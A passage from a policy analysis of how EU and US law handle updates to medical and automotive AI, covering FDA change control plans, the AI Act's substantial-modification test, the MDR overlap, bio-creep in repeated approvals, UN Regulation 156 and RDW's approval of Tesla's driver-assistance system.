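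- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together, and explains how the protocol keeps the risks under control.

A plan cannot give the device a new intended use, such as turning software that detects strokes into software that detects tumours. The FDA also recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate, rather than a general promise to keep improving the algorithm. Small changes that would never have needed an application do not belong in a plan.

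The FDA does not seem to publish a count of authorised devices that have a plan, so it is hard to judge how well the system works. Plans may also suit some products badly. A manufacturer whose device relies on another company's language model may be unable to describe the next version of that model in advance. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asks for views on evaluating generative AI medical devices before sale and monitoring them afterwards.

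The AI Act takes the same basic approach as section 515C but in far less detail. It requires a description of the planned changes and of the measures that ensure compliance. Guidelines that might explain how specific this description must be have not been published yet. In the meantime, a European maker could reasonably use the American structure, since a plan with test methods and pass marks is good evidence that the maker foresaw a change.

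### One plan and two updates

Suppose the maker of the stroke software has a plan that lets it retrain the program on new scans from the scanner types listed in the instructions. The plan's only pass mark is a sensitivity (the share of blocked arteries the program catches) of at least 90% on a fixed test set of 2,000 scans. The set has 500 scans that show a blockage and 1,500 that are clear. The original version catches 470 of the 500 blockages (94%) and wrongly flags 150 of the clear scans (10%).

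Two years later, the maker retrains the program on 30,000 newer scans from the same types of scanner. The new version catches 458 blockages (91.6%) and passes. In the United States, the maker can release it without a new application. In the EU, the update is not a substantial modification if the first conformity assessment included the same plan.

Yet the new version misses 42 blockages, while the original missed 30. It also raises only 90 false alarms, down from 150, which may be why the maker wants to release it. Doctors would disagree about whether to accept that trade-off, but the plan does not require anyone to consult them. A version that flagged almost every scan would also pass easily, because the plan has no limit on false alarms. A plan needs pass marks for both missed blockages and false alarms.

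A result of 91.6% on 500 scans also has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, so the true sensitivity may be slightly below 90%. The plan could require the lower end of that range to stay above the pass mark.

The maker now wants to add support for a new type of scanner. It retrains the program again, and the new version catches 465 of the 500 blockages in the test set, or 93%. That is better than the previous update, but it doesn't measure how well the program works on the new scanner, because none of the 2,000 test scans came from one. The plan covers retraining only for the listed scanners, so this change needs the FDA's review. When the maker collects 200 scans of blocked arteries from the new scanner, the program catches 166, or 83%.

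The update is a substantial modification under the AI Act. The maker did not foresee the new scanner, and the update changes the conditions of use in the instructions, which are part of the intended purpose. The fall to 83% also casts doubt on the program's accuracy. For an unforeseen change, either the new conditions of use or the doubt about accuracy is enough.

The maker could have planned for this too. The FDA accepts plans that extend a device to new kinds of input if they describe the extension and how the maker will test it. A suitable plan might have allowed new scanners if the program caught at least 90% of blockages in 200 scans from each one. The update would then have fit the plan's description but failed its test, so the maker could not have released it.

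### How acceptable updates can add up to a worse product

The plan in this example compares every version with the same pass mark. A plan could instead compare each version with the one before it and allow a small loss, since no test can prove that two versions are exactly equal. If the permitted loss were one percentage point, the stroke software could fall from 94% to 88% over six updates. Each update would pass, although nobody would have approved that drop in a single update.

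Statisticians call this "bio-creep". The term comes from drug trials, in which researchers often try to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug is compared with the one before it, the standard can slowly fall until an approved drug hardly works.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021), in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*, studied the same process in medical software. They simulated a developer that keeps proposing modifications and an automatic policy that approves or rejects each one using test data. Bio-creep occurred regularly under simple policies that did not control the rate of mistakes over the whole series of modifications.

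Part of the cause is luck. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of passing an update that it should reject. If the developer proposes 20 such updates, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. If the rule compares each version with the last, the bad version then becomes the standard for the next one.

Feng and co-authors propose two policies that limit mistakes across the series of updates. One limits the expected number of bad approvals over a period, and the other limits the share of approvals that are bad. Under both, each test uses up some of the tolerance for error and a successful update restores some, so a developer that proposes many poor updates soon faces stricter tests. A new version must also pass comparisons with earlier approved versions as well as the latest, which prevents a long series of small losses. In the simulations, these policies controlled bio-creep without much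 reducing the number of good updates approved.

The guarantees hold only if the population and the source of the data stay the same. This is a serious limitation, because a change in the population is one of the main reasons to update a medical program. The results show that bio-creep can happen even when both stay the same, and that better statistical methods can largely prevent it in that case. They do not show how often it happens to real products.

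A fixed pass mark on a fixed test set, as in the stroke example, stops the measured sensitivity from falling below 90%. But if the maker trains thirty versions and releases the one that scores best on the same 500 blockages, part of that score is luck. After five years, the test set may also no longer resemble the hospital's patients, so a program could keep passing while it gets worse at its actual job. Fresh test scans solve both problems, but they are expensive because specialists have to label them.

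The law mostly treats each change separately. Article 3(23) concerns "a change", but ten small updates could together affect compliance even if none does so alone. Schnurr suggests that regulators consider checking periodically whether a series of minor updates has become a substantial modification, though the paper warns of the extra work for companies. American law has a narrower safeguard. When another manufacturer seeks clearance for a similar device, section 515C allows a comparison only with the version the FDA originally authorised, not a version later changed under a plan. The original product can still decline, but this rule keeps that decline from lowering the standard for its competitors.

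The AI Act provides for periodic re-assessment in some cases. Under Article 44, certificates issued by notified bodies last at most five years for AI systems under Annex I and four years for those under Annex III, and extending them requires a re-assessment. The bank assesses its credit-scoring model without a notified body, so the model has no certificate to expire. If the bank planned its quarterly retraining properly, the model could go through forty updates in ten years without a second conformity assessment under the AI Act.

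## Medical devices: both sets of rules at once

Whenever the maker of the stroke software changes its product, it has to apply two legal tests. One is the AI Act's test for a substantial modification. The other comes from the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), Regulation (EU) 2017/745, which took effect in 2021 and has its own rules on changes. The AI Act did not amend those rules, so the two tests are worded differently and can lead to different results.

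This arrangement may not last. The European Commission wants to take medical devices out of most of the AI Act, and the European Parliament's health committee voted on the proposal that includes this change on 3 December 2026.

### How device law treats a change

The MDR sorts devices into four risk classes: I (lowest), IIa, IIb and III. The class determines how closely a notified body examines the device and any later changes. EU guidance on software lists image analysis for treatment decisions in acute stroke as an example of class III, so the stroke software probably belongs there. A maker whose program only moves urgent scans up the radiologist's queue might argue for a lower class.

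For a class III device, the notified body examines the technical documentation and issues a certificate for that product. Under section 4.10 of Annex IX, the maker then needs the notified body's approval for any change that could affect the device's safety and performance or the conditions for its use. The notified body decides whether the change needs a new conformity assessment or only a supplement to the existing certificate. Even an update that improves the software needs approval, because it affects the device's performance.

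The rules are looser for most software in classes IIa and IIb. The notified body mainly approves the maker's quality management system and examines the technical files of only a sample of products. The maker must report plans for substantial changes to that system or to the range of devices it covers, but section 4.10 does not apply. The maker's contract with the notified body partly makes up for this, because the MDR requires such contracts to deal with changes to a device's approved design and intended use.

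A third test applies to devices certified before the MDR. They can stay on the market until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their class, but only if their design and intended purpose do not change significantly. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which includes the national device authorities, has published guidance on this test with a flowchart for software. Roughly speaking, a changed algorithm, a new architecture or a new diagnostic feature is a significant change, while bug fixes and security patches are not.

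The flowchart is poorly suited to retraining, which doesn't change the architecture but may change every output. It also doesn't formally apply to devices that already have an MDR certificate. The test creates the same bad incentive as the AI Act's grace period.

### Two tests for one update

The main official document on how the two laws fit together is MDCG's *FAQ on Interplay between MDR/IVDR and the AI Act* (June 2025). The AI Board, made up of member states' representatives, also endorsed it. The FAQ is not binding, and it predates the Omnibus, so it gives August 2027 as the start of the high-risk rules for devices instead of August 2028. MDCG also reasoned that each copy of a device counts separately, so copies sold after the start date would have to comply. That answer is out of date because the amended AI Act exempts the whole type and model.

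In the FAQ, MDCG leaves open whether the AI Act's substantial modifications will match the changes that need a new assessment under device law. It calls substantial modification an "autonomous concept" of the AI Act and says that its meaning for devices will have to be worked out once the Commission has published its guidelines. Until then, manufacturers cannot be sure that their notified body will read the two tests the same way.

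The table applies them to three updates of the stroke software. It assumes that the software is in class III and that the maker did not plan any of the updates in the first assessment.

| Update | Device law | AI Act | Different answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new scans from the same types of scanner | Needs approval, because it could affect performance | Needs a new assessment only if it affects compliance | Often |
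| Support for a new type of scanner | Needs approval, because the conditions of use change | Needs a new assessment, because the intended purpose changes | No |
| A lower threshold for raising an alert | Needs approval, because it could affect performance | Unclear | Possibly |

Suppose the retrained version catches 94.2% of blocked arteries instead of 94%, without raising more false alarms. The maker still needs approval under device law, since retraining could have affected performance in ways the tests missed. Under the AI Act alone, the maker could release the update, because it can reasonably conclude that the old assessment still shows compliance.

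A change to the alert threshold is harder to classify. Suppose the program raises an alarm when it estimates the probability of a blockage at above 50%, and the maker lowers that threshold to 35%. The underlying model stays the same, but doctors will see more alarms, both true and false. Article 15 of the AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the maker must state the accuracy in the instructions. The update makes the stated figures wrong, though the new accuracy may be just as appropriate. Too many false alarms could also lead doctors to ignore the software, which would be a problem for human oversight under Article 14. A small change to the threshold is probably not a substantial modification and a large one probably is, but nobody has said how large the change must be to count as one.

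The AI Act's test is sometimes stricter than device law's, so manufacturers cannot ignore it. Suppose an update stops the software from saving a record of each alarm, to free up storage. This does not change what the doctor sees, so the maker may well not need approval under device law. But Article 12 of the AI Act requires the system to record events automatically, so the update affects compliance and is a substantial modification.

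The two laws do not strictly conflict, because the maker can obey both by waiting until it has satisfied both tests. The same notified body can handle the two, but complying with both still adds work and delays the update. The delay matters most when the update is meant to correct drift, because hospitals keep using the worse version in the meantime.

When a change needs review, device law allows a supplement, which takes less work than a full reassessment, while the AI Act provides only for a new conformity assessment. Since the AI Act sends medical devices through the device procedure, a notified body could perhaps accept a supplement as enough for both laws. That would be sensible, but the FAQ does not settle whether it is allowed.

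### Changes planned in advance

Under the AI Act, a change that the maker planned in the first assessment is not a substantial modification. MDCG concludes that it does not count as a change to the certified device under section 4.10 of the MDR either. One plan can therefore cover both laws, which is probably the document's most useful answer for adaptive AI.

The legal basis is rather weak, though. Section 4.10 depends on what a change could do to the device, and has no exception for changes the maker foresaw. The best defence of MDCG's view is that the notified body approved the plan with the device, so an update that follows the plan is part of what it certified. That seems right to the extent that the plan is specific.

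It is also unclear which updates qualify. In its answer, MDCG first discusses systems that keep learning after sale, then refers more generally to changes the manufacturer has determined in advance. The reasoning applies at least as well to ordinary updates, since the manufacturer can test those before release. A manufacturer would still be wise to get its notified body's agreement in writing.

MDCG wants plans to specify the changes clearly, describe the performance expected at the start and explain how the maker will validate later changes. This guidance is much less detailed than the FDA's guidance on change control plans. When the FAQ came out, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a global group of regulators, was working on guidance about such plans. MDCG expected to base EU guidance on that work.

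### Monitoring the device in use

Device law already requires manufacturers to look for declining performance, although it does not use the word "drift". Under Article 83 of the MDR, the manufacturer must actively collect and analyse data on the device's quality, performance and safety for as long as the device is in use. The manufacturer's monitoring plan must include indicators and threshold values for checking whether the benefits still outweigh the risks.

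As part of this work, the maker carries out post-market clinical follow-up, gathering clinical data on the device in ordinary use to check that the evidence behind the approval still holds. For the stroke software, this could mean comparing a year of alarms at several hospitals with the patients' final diagnoses. Makers can skip this follow-up if they justify the decision. Makers of class IIb and III devices must also update a safety report at least once a year, and a notified body reviews the reports on class III devices.

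How well this catches drift depends on which indicators the maker chooses. Counting complaints will miss most of it. If the software overlooks a blocked artery and the radiologist finds it, there may be nothing to complain about. If the radiologist overlooks it too, the hospital may never connect the patient's stroke with the software. Comparing alarms with diagnoses works far better, but the maker needs the hospitals' help to do it.

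Article 72 of the AI Act imposes a parallel duty, and manufacturers may add its elements to their existing MDR plan if the protection is equivalent. MDCG stresses that the basic obligation to monitor the device stays the same. But three things are new.

First, the maker must use the data to check that the system still complies with Articles 8 to 15, which cover more than safety and performance. For example, if a hospital's patients become much older than those in the training data, the maker has to consider whether the training data are still representative, even if nobody has yet recorded more errors.

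Second, the maker must look at how its system interacts with other AI systems, where relevant. MDCG calls this the major change in monitoring. It is the duty most likely to catch a problem like the one in Schnurr's hospital example, where recalibrating one program disrupted another that relied on its risk ratings.

Third, the hospital, as a deployer, must monitor the system's operation and inform the manufacturer where relevant. MDCG warns that a deployer is not the same as a "user" in the MDR, which means the individual professional or layperson who uses the device. The difference matters for detecting drift, because a single radiologist may see a handful of blocked arteries in a month and is unlikely to notice that the software now misses 10% of them instead of 6%. The hospital has a better chance of noticing because it can pool the cases.

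If a hospital builds software for its own patients and meets certain conditions, the MDR exempts the software from assessment by a notified body. According to MDCG, the software is therefore not high-risk under the AI Act, and the duties in this section that depend on high-risk status do not apply. The MDR still requires the hospital to review its experience with the software and correct problems. But if it trains its own stroke model, no outside assessor has to look at the model or at how the hospital updates it. MDCG recognises the risk and promises further guidance.

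### The notified bodies

For commercial devices, most of this depends on the notified bodies, which will have to judge training data, human oversight and change plans as well as clinical evidence. The AI Act gives them new access to the training and testing data sets where relevant, and to the trained model if other checks are not enough. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the maker must retrain the system before applying again.

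But notified bodies will not use these tools on every product. MDCG confirms that the MDR's sampling rules also apply to the AI Act part of the assessment. For a class IIa program, the notified body may check the company's procedures and read the technical file of a different product in the same category. The program could then go on sale even though no outside assessor has examined its training data. Sampling is a reasonable way to save time on products that stay the same and resemble each other, such as surgical instruments, but it works less well for AI because two programs from the same company can fail in quite different ways.

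When the MDR took effect, there were very few notified bodies under it, which created a bottleneck, and the EU has repeatedly extended the deadlines for older devices. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) counts 51 such bodies, but the AI Act could cause a similar, smaller bottleneck if many of them need to hire AI experts at the same time.

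The Omnibus tries to prevent this by letting an organisation submit a single application for designation under both the AI Act and a sector law. Existing notified bodies must apply by 28 January 2028, about six months before the high-risk rules start for devices, so some may still be waiting for a decision when the rules begin.

A notified body's designation also includes codes for the kinds of AI it is competent to assess, including a separate code for systems that learn from their environment. The separate code makes sense because an assessor has to judge the limits on such a system's learning as well as its current version. But hardly any medical products learn in use, so notified bodies have little commercial reason to seek the code. If few of them have it, a company with such a product may struggle to find an assessor, which would keep these products rare.

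### The dispute over one regime or two

The Commission published its proposal to revise the MDR on 16 December 2025. Most of it has nothing to do with AI. Amand-Eeckhout (2026), of the European Parliament's research service, traces the proposal to an evaluation that found unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks, uncertainty for companies and delays for patients.

But Article 4 of the proposal would move the MDR and the related regulation on in vitro diagnostics (such as blood tests) from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. Almost none of the AI Act's high-risk duties would then apply directly to medical AI. Instead, a new Article 5(8) of the MDR would use the same weak wording as vehicle law, requiring the Commission to "take into account" Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act when it adopts certain further rules on devices with high-risk AI.

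The same question came up in the Omnibus negotiations. According to the Portuguese institute IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*, Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026 and sent the file back for negotiation with the member states. Talks on Parliament's plan to move every Section A law to Section B ended on 28 April without an agreement, and the deal reached in May left medical devices in Section A.

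However, the revision of the MDR, which is a separate law, still contained the move. In September, TÜV-Verband warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* that the MDR reform might take medical devices out of the AI Act. TÜV-Verband represents the German technical inspection companies, some of which are notified bodies for medical devices.

Parliament's health committee approved its version of the revision on 3 December. That version largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband said in response the same day that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. This suggests the text still includes the move to Section B or something close to it.

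The full Parliament is expected to vote on the revision in December 2026 (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026). The member states must also agree to it, so it cannot become law before 2027.

If the Commission's proposal becomes law and takes effect before 2 August 2028, medical devices may never come under the AI Act's high-risk rules directly. Meanwhile, manufacturers and notified bodies still have to prepare for those rules. The Commission also has to decide by August 2027 which duties to limit for medical devices under Article 2(13), although it has proposed removing nearly all of them.

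### The case for a single regime

The industry's best argument is that one expert assessor should apply one set of rules. MedTech Europe, the device manufacturers' trade association, welcomed Parliament's position in March on these grounds in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*. The association says Parliament kept the requirements on human oversight, transparency, robustness, data governance and logging, and only wanted the specialised notified bodies to check them within the MDR's own procedure. RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* reports that experts at a Barcelona conference also called for a more streamlined framework.

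The argument has some force for adaptive AI. Applying two tests to every update makes it slower and riskier to release, and a company that fears a new assessment may put off retraining. Small companies make up about 90% of the device industry, according to the European Commission, and they are the least able to pay for legal advice on whether a lower alert threshold is a substantial modification.

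Notified bodies already check the AI Act's requirements within the MDR procedure. A move to Section B would stop those requirements from applying directly. MedTech Europe says they would remain intact, but that would be true only if device law adopted them in full, which the Commission's wording does not guarantee.

The evidence on the cost of the overlap is also weaker than it looks. The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply to devices yet, so every cost figure is a forecast. The evaluation behind the Commission's proposal found problems with device law, including delays, but the high-risk rules cannot have caused them.

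One such figure is 600,000 euros, from DIGITALEUROPE, which represents technology companies. The relevant cost here is the additional cost for a company that already complies with the MDR. The maker of the stroke software already has a quality management system, a risk file and a monitoring plan, so an estimate for a software company that has to build all of these from nothing would be far too high for it. A one-off cost for the whole company is also very different from a cost for each product or update.

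Even a correct estimate of the total cost would not show how much the move to Section B would save. Suppose that 400,000 of the 600,000 euros went on better training data, logging and tests, and 200,000 on duplicate paperwork and legal advice. If device law took over the requirements in full, the company would still spend the 400,000, and the move would save at most 200,000. It could save the full 600,000 only if the requirements disappeared. The industry therefore cannot argue both that the move would save nearly all the cost and that it would preserve all the safeguards.

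### The case for keeping the AI Act's safeguards

The German Medical Association (2026) supports the aims of the MDR revision and most of its contents, but it objects to the move, mainly because the MDR has no concept of a deployer. Article 26 of the AI Act requires hospitals and practices to assign people to oversee a high-risk system, to control the input data and to monitor how the system works. If Article 26 no longer applied, nobody would clearly be responsible for these tasks. The association wants to keep these duties even though much of the work would fall to the doctors it represents.

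The association also objects to how the Commission would replace the lost rules. It argues that delegated acts are not enough for matters as important as human oversight, which belong in the regulation itself, where Parliament and the member states decide on them. It wants the Commission to "include" the AI Act's requirements instead of taking them into account, and Article 5(8) to mention deployers' duties explicitly. If the move happens anyway, the association asks that it take effect only once the replacement rules apply. Otherwise, there could be a period when neither law covers the specific risks of AI.

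This last request seems hard to oppose, because the Omnibus gives the Commission a deadline for the replacement rules on machinery but the proposal for medical devices has none.

In the authorities' own FAQ, MDCG acknowledges that device law deals with the risks of medical software but does not explicitly address risks specific to AI, which supports the critics on a more basic point. A defender of the move could reply that general duties are often enough. For example, the MDR requires clinical data that represent the intended patients, which indirectly forces the maker to consider its training data. This reply is fair for the accuracy of a new product but less convincing for feedback loops or logs, which assessors may overlook.

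The TÜV-Verband's position deserves a little more suspicion because its members sell assessments. MedTech Europe's members pay for those assessments, so they have the opposite commercial interest.

### Which duties on drift would survive

The table shows what would happen to the duties that matter most for a changing system if the EU moved medical devices to Section B on the Commission's terms and left the relevant parts of the MDR unchanged.

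| Duty or rule | AI Act | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| The maker monitors the device's performance | Article 72 | Survives under the MDR |
| The maker checks interactions with other AI systems | Article 72 | Survives only as part of general duties on software risks |
| A notified body reviews important updates | Article 43(4) | Survives for class III, with weaker rules for most other software |
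| Changes planned in advance need no new assessment | Article 43(4) | Needs a new basis in device law |
| The maker controls training data, keeps logs and limits feedback loops | Articles 10, 12 and 15 | The Commission must take these duties into account |
| Notified bodies can see training data and models | Annex VII | Only a general right to necessary information survives |
| The hospital monitors the system and informs the maker | Article 26 | Disappears, unless other law requires it |

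Manufacturers would therefore keep their core duties. Device law would still require the maker of the stroke software to monitor its accuracy and, for a class III product, to get approval for any update that could affect that accuracy. For retraining, the MDR's test is arguably the stricter one anyway.

Manufacturers would lose the rule on planned changes. MDCG's view that such changes need no approval under the MDR relies on Article 43(4) of the AI Act, which would no longer apply to devices. Without a replacement, manufacturers would have one test instead of two, but they might need approval for every retraining that the AI Act would have let them plan in advance. A revised MDR should have its own rule on change plans, whatever happens to Annex I.

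The most serious loss would be the hospital's duty under the AI Act to help the manufacturer monitor its product. The manufacturer would still have to do that monitoring after the move, and it needs the hospital's diagnoses to check whether the alarms are still right. National rules for operators of medical devices, such as Germany's, could fill part of this gap, but they differ between countries. A manufacturer can also ask for the data in its sales contract, though a small company selling to a large hospital group may not be able to insist.

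## Vehicles: type approval and updates over the air

The AI Act places almost no direct duties on a company that makes steering software for cars. Vehicle law therefore determines whether anyone must check updates to that software or monitor its performance. Regulation (EU) 2018/858 sets out how vehicle approval works in the EU. Many of the technical requirements come from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), where governments agree on vehicle regulations that the EU then applies.

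### How an approval changes with the car

A manufacturer applies to one national authority, such as RDW, with an information package that describes the vehicle type. If the type passes its tests, the authority grants an approval that is normally valid in every member state. Under Article 33, the manufacturer must report any later change to the details in the package without delay. The authority then decides what the change requires:

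- A revision is enough if the type still complies and no test needs repeating.
- An extension is necessary if the authority needs further tests or inspections to confirm that the type complies, or if information on the certificate itself changes.
- A new approval is necessary if the change is too large for the old one.

Under type approval, the manufacturer only has to report changes to the details recorded in the information package, and new software can make a car drive differently without changing any of them. Type approval may therefore be less strict than it looks beside the AI Act, under which the provider judges whether its own update is a substantial modification.

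An extension also does not settle what happens to cars already on the road, because national registration law applies to them. In a presentation for the carmaker Stellantis, Zastrow (2021) called for countries to harmonise these laws so that manufacturers could send registered cars updates that affect their approval.

### UN Regulation 156, step by step

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) deals with software updates. It covers updates in a workshop as well as wireless ones, as the software company itemis points out. A change to the settings counts as an update even if the rest of the program stays the same. The procedure works as follows:

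1. The authority audits the manufacturer's software update management system, meaning the processes by which the company prepares, checks, documents and delivers updates. The certificate lasts at most three years.
2. The manufacturer gives the software behind an approval an identification number, the RXSWIN. The X stands for the number of the UN regulation concerned. For steering, which Regulation 79 covers, the number would begin with "RX79", in an example from the testing company UL.
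3. Before each update, the manufacturer assesses whether it affects anything that an authority has approved, and records the answer.
4. If it does, the manufacturer takes the update to the authority, which may repeat tests before it extends the approval or grants a new one. The software then gets a new RXSWIN.
5. If it does not, the manufacturer can release the update without asking anyone.

The manufacturer must also tell the car's user about the update. If a wireless update fails, the car must return to the previous version or go into a safe state.

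Most of the difficulty is in the third step. The manufacturer has to consider whether the update changes any parameter that defines an approved system, adds or alters functions, or requires new entries in the information package, and whether the old test results still cover the car. It must also have a process for identifying which other systems in the car depend on the updated one. That process would catch a problem like the one in Schnurr's hospital example, where recalibrating one program disrupted another. Dependencies are easier to trace in a car because one company is responsible for the whole vehicle.

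The RXSWIN has to change only when an update leads to an extension or a new approval, so two cars can show the same number and run different software. An inspector who reads the number also needs the manufacturer's register, which lists the software versions that correspond to it.

The details are still under discussion. *UN R156*, an entry in the GlobalAutoRegs database of vehicle rule-making, summarises a question about the newer version of the regulation. On the reading it describes, a manufacturer that updates registered cars needs an RXSWIN for every approval it assesses in the process, except for systems it does not plan to update.

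### The rules for assistance and for automated driving

Regulation 156 governs the software update process. Other regulations set requirements for what the software does, and they differ depending on how much of the driving the car takes over.

| Rules | What they cover | Safety management | Monitoring in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024 | Assistance with steering and speed while the driver supervises | The authority assesses the manufacturer's safety processes | Reports on safety-critical incidents, and on performance at least once a year |
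| UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021 | Automated lane keeping, with a driver who can take over on request | The authority assesses the manufacturer's safety processes | The manufacturer monitors incidents that the system causes and reports critical ones |
| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | Fully automated vehicles | The authority audits a safety management system | Reports on safety-relevant events and regular reports on performance |
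| UN Regulation 185, adopted in June 2026 | Automated driving systems, including those without a driver | A safety management system and a safety case | Monitoring and reporting after deployment |

On 24 June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted UN Regulation 185 and a global technical regulation on the same subject, the first worldwide rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval, while countries that do not, such as the United States, can also use the global technical regulation. UN Regulation 156 took about seven months from adoption to entry into force. At the same pace, Regulation 185 would take effect in January 2027.

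The global text requires a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system can drive safely. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the other main elements as a safety management system, monitoring after deployment, and validation by simulation, track tests and road tests. This approach suits software that changes because a manufacturer can update the argument along with the product, whereas a fixed list of track tests may miss whatever is new.

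The EU's own regulation on fully automated vehicles has had a more limited reach. Approval under it corresponds to small-series approval, as the legal news service Out-Law explains, and Regulation 2018/858 limits such series to 1,500 passenger cars of each type per year.

The line between driver assistance and automated driving is also moving. In early 2026, a UNECE working party sent a second set of amendments to Regulation 171 for a vote in June. They would allow more hands-off driving and more manoeuvres that the system starts itself. Norway's representative objected that this might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The distinction matters because driver-assistance systems need less evidence of safety, since a human is expected to catch their mistakes. A separate proposal from May would require manufacturers to show at least every three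 years that their safety management still complies, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171*.

Type approval is poorly suited to cars that keep learning on the road. Every car has to match the approved type, but cars that learned separately would soon differ from it and from each other. Regulation 156 would not cover these changes, because it defines an update as a package that upgrades the software to a new version, and a car that adjusts its own parameters receives no package. Manufacturers avoid the problem by training the software centrally and sending the same finished version to every car. The authority can examine that version before release, but a mistake in it reaches the whole fleet.

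### An update that replaces the perception network

Suppose a manufacturer has 200,000 cars on the road with a driver-assistance system approved under Regulation 171. A neural network identifies lane markings, vehicles and pedestrians in the camera images. The manufacturer has trained a better network and wants to send it to every car.

The manufacturer is the first to decide whether the update affects the approval. It could argue that it has only improved a component, because the update adds no function and does not change the speed range, the steering limits or the timing of the warnings to the driver.

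That argument is weak because the test results came from a car with the old network and show little about how the car behaves with a new one, even if the rest of the software is identical. The manufacturer should therefore conclude that the old results may no longer cover the car, and take the update to the authority. The evidence would include the manufacturer's own comparison of the two networks, its analysis of new hazards, and repeats of the approval tests that depend on perception. The authority can have an independent technical service run those tests.

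Repeating the tests may still not show how the car's behaviour has changed. Suppose the new network recognises pedestrians earlier at night but more often mistakes the shadow of a bridge for an obstacle. The old version braked needlessly once per 100,000 km, and the new one does so once per 40,000 km. If each car drives 1,000 km a month with the system on, the fleet covers 200 million km, and false brakings rise from 2,000 to 5,000 a month. Some will lead to rear-end collisions.

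If the authority repeats 1,000 test runs of 5 km each, it should expect 0.05 false brakings from the old version over those 5,000 km and 0.125 from the new one. It will most likely see none from either. The update would then pass with no change to any approved parameter, even though the cars would brake for shadows two and a half times as often as before.

Only data from the fleet can reveal such a change. Regulation 171 requires the manufacturer to monitor the system in use, but a false braking that causes no crash may not count as a safety-critical incident. It might then appear only in the yearly report, up to a year after the update, and only if the report includes that figure. A cautious authority could approve the update on condition that the manufacturer first sends it to 2,000 cars. Those cars would drive 2 million km in a month. Over that distance, the old version would brake falsely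 about 20 times and the new one about 50 times, a difference large enough to notice.

If the manufacturer wrongly decides that the update does not affect the approval, the authority may not find out until it audits the records or investigates a crash. The Commission can fine a manufacturer up to 30,000 euros per non-compliant vehicle, which is enough to discourage obvious abuse but does less to discourage manufacturers from interpreting an unclear rule in their own favor.

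Regulation 156 also has no equivalent of the AI Act's provision for planned changes or the FDA's change control plans. A manufacturer cannot ask an authority to approve next year's retraining in advance by describing the tests the retrained system will have to pass. That keeps the authority involved in important updates, but it gives the manufacturer a reason to classify an update as unimportant.

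### Tesla's system in the Netherlands

RDW's approval of Tesla's driver-assistance system is an unusual example of these rules in practice. Some of the system's functions go beyond what Regulation 171 allowed. Article 39 of Regulation 2018/858 lets an authority approve new technology that conflicts with existing rules if tests show it is at least as safe. Until the EU authorises the exemption, the approval is provisional and valid only in the authority's own country, though other countries may recognise it.

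RDW granted the approval on 10 April 2026, according to the Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026). EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026) reports that Finland recognised it on 10 November, by which time at least nine other countries had done the same.

RDW has described its evidence in general terms but has not published the underlying data, because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during type approval. RDW carried out more than 1,000 test runs over more than 3,000 hours and used data from 1.8 million km of driving in Europe with the system. It compared test vehicles with the system to recent Teslas without it, and its own data experts reviewed Tesla's statistics.

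If trained test drivers drove the cars with the system, the comparison may not apply to ordinary owners, who can get bored and stop paying attention after a few months. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety organisation, raised the risk of overreliance during prolonged use in *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026).

In April, RDW described the system as safer than other driver-assistance systems because it monitors the driver strictly, but in June RDW made the weaker claim that it is "at least as safe".

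By then, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million km with no "relevant incidents". That is reassuring about frequent, obvious failures but proves little about fatal ones. Dutch roads have roughly one death per 200 million km of driving. Even if the system were three times as dangerous, the chance of no deaths in 24 million km would be about 70%.

Reuters consulted 11 traffic-safety researchers about safety statistics that Tesla had given to regulators, and ten were critical. The Dutch infrastructure minister nevertheless declined to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*). RDW replied that it had checked the data and had not relied on Tesla's information alone. In October, *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) described emails in which Tesla pressed RDW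 to reduce its review and objected to a bill of 365,000 euros. The emails do not show that RDW gave in to the pressure.

### The November update

The update that RDW approved in November is the best public example of how an authority handles a change. Tesla asked for the changes, and RDW assessed them before release. The update cuts the speed margin from 50% to 10%, resets it to zero each time the car starts, and turns other speed-related functions off by default. The system is also now called Tesla Assisted Driving.

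According to IT之家, RDW concluded that the approval still applied under the same conditions, so it did not amend the approval documents. It also informed the nine other EU countries that had recognised the approval by then.

This is reasonable for a change that makes the car slower, but it shows how much an approval can cover. On a road with a limit of 100 km/h, the same certificate covered a car that would drive at 150 and one that would not exceed 110. Unless RDW has recorded the lower margin as a condition, Tesla could argue that the original approval allows it to raise the margin again.

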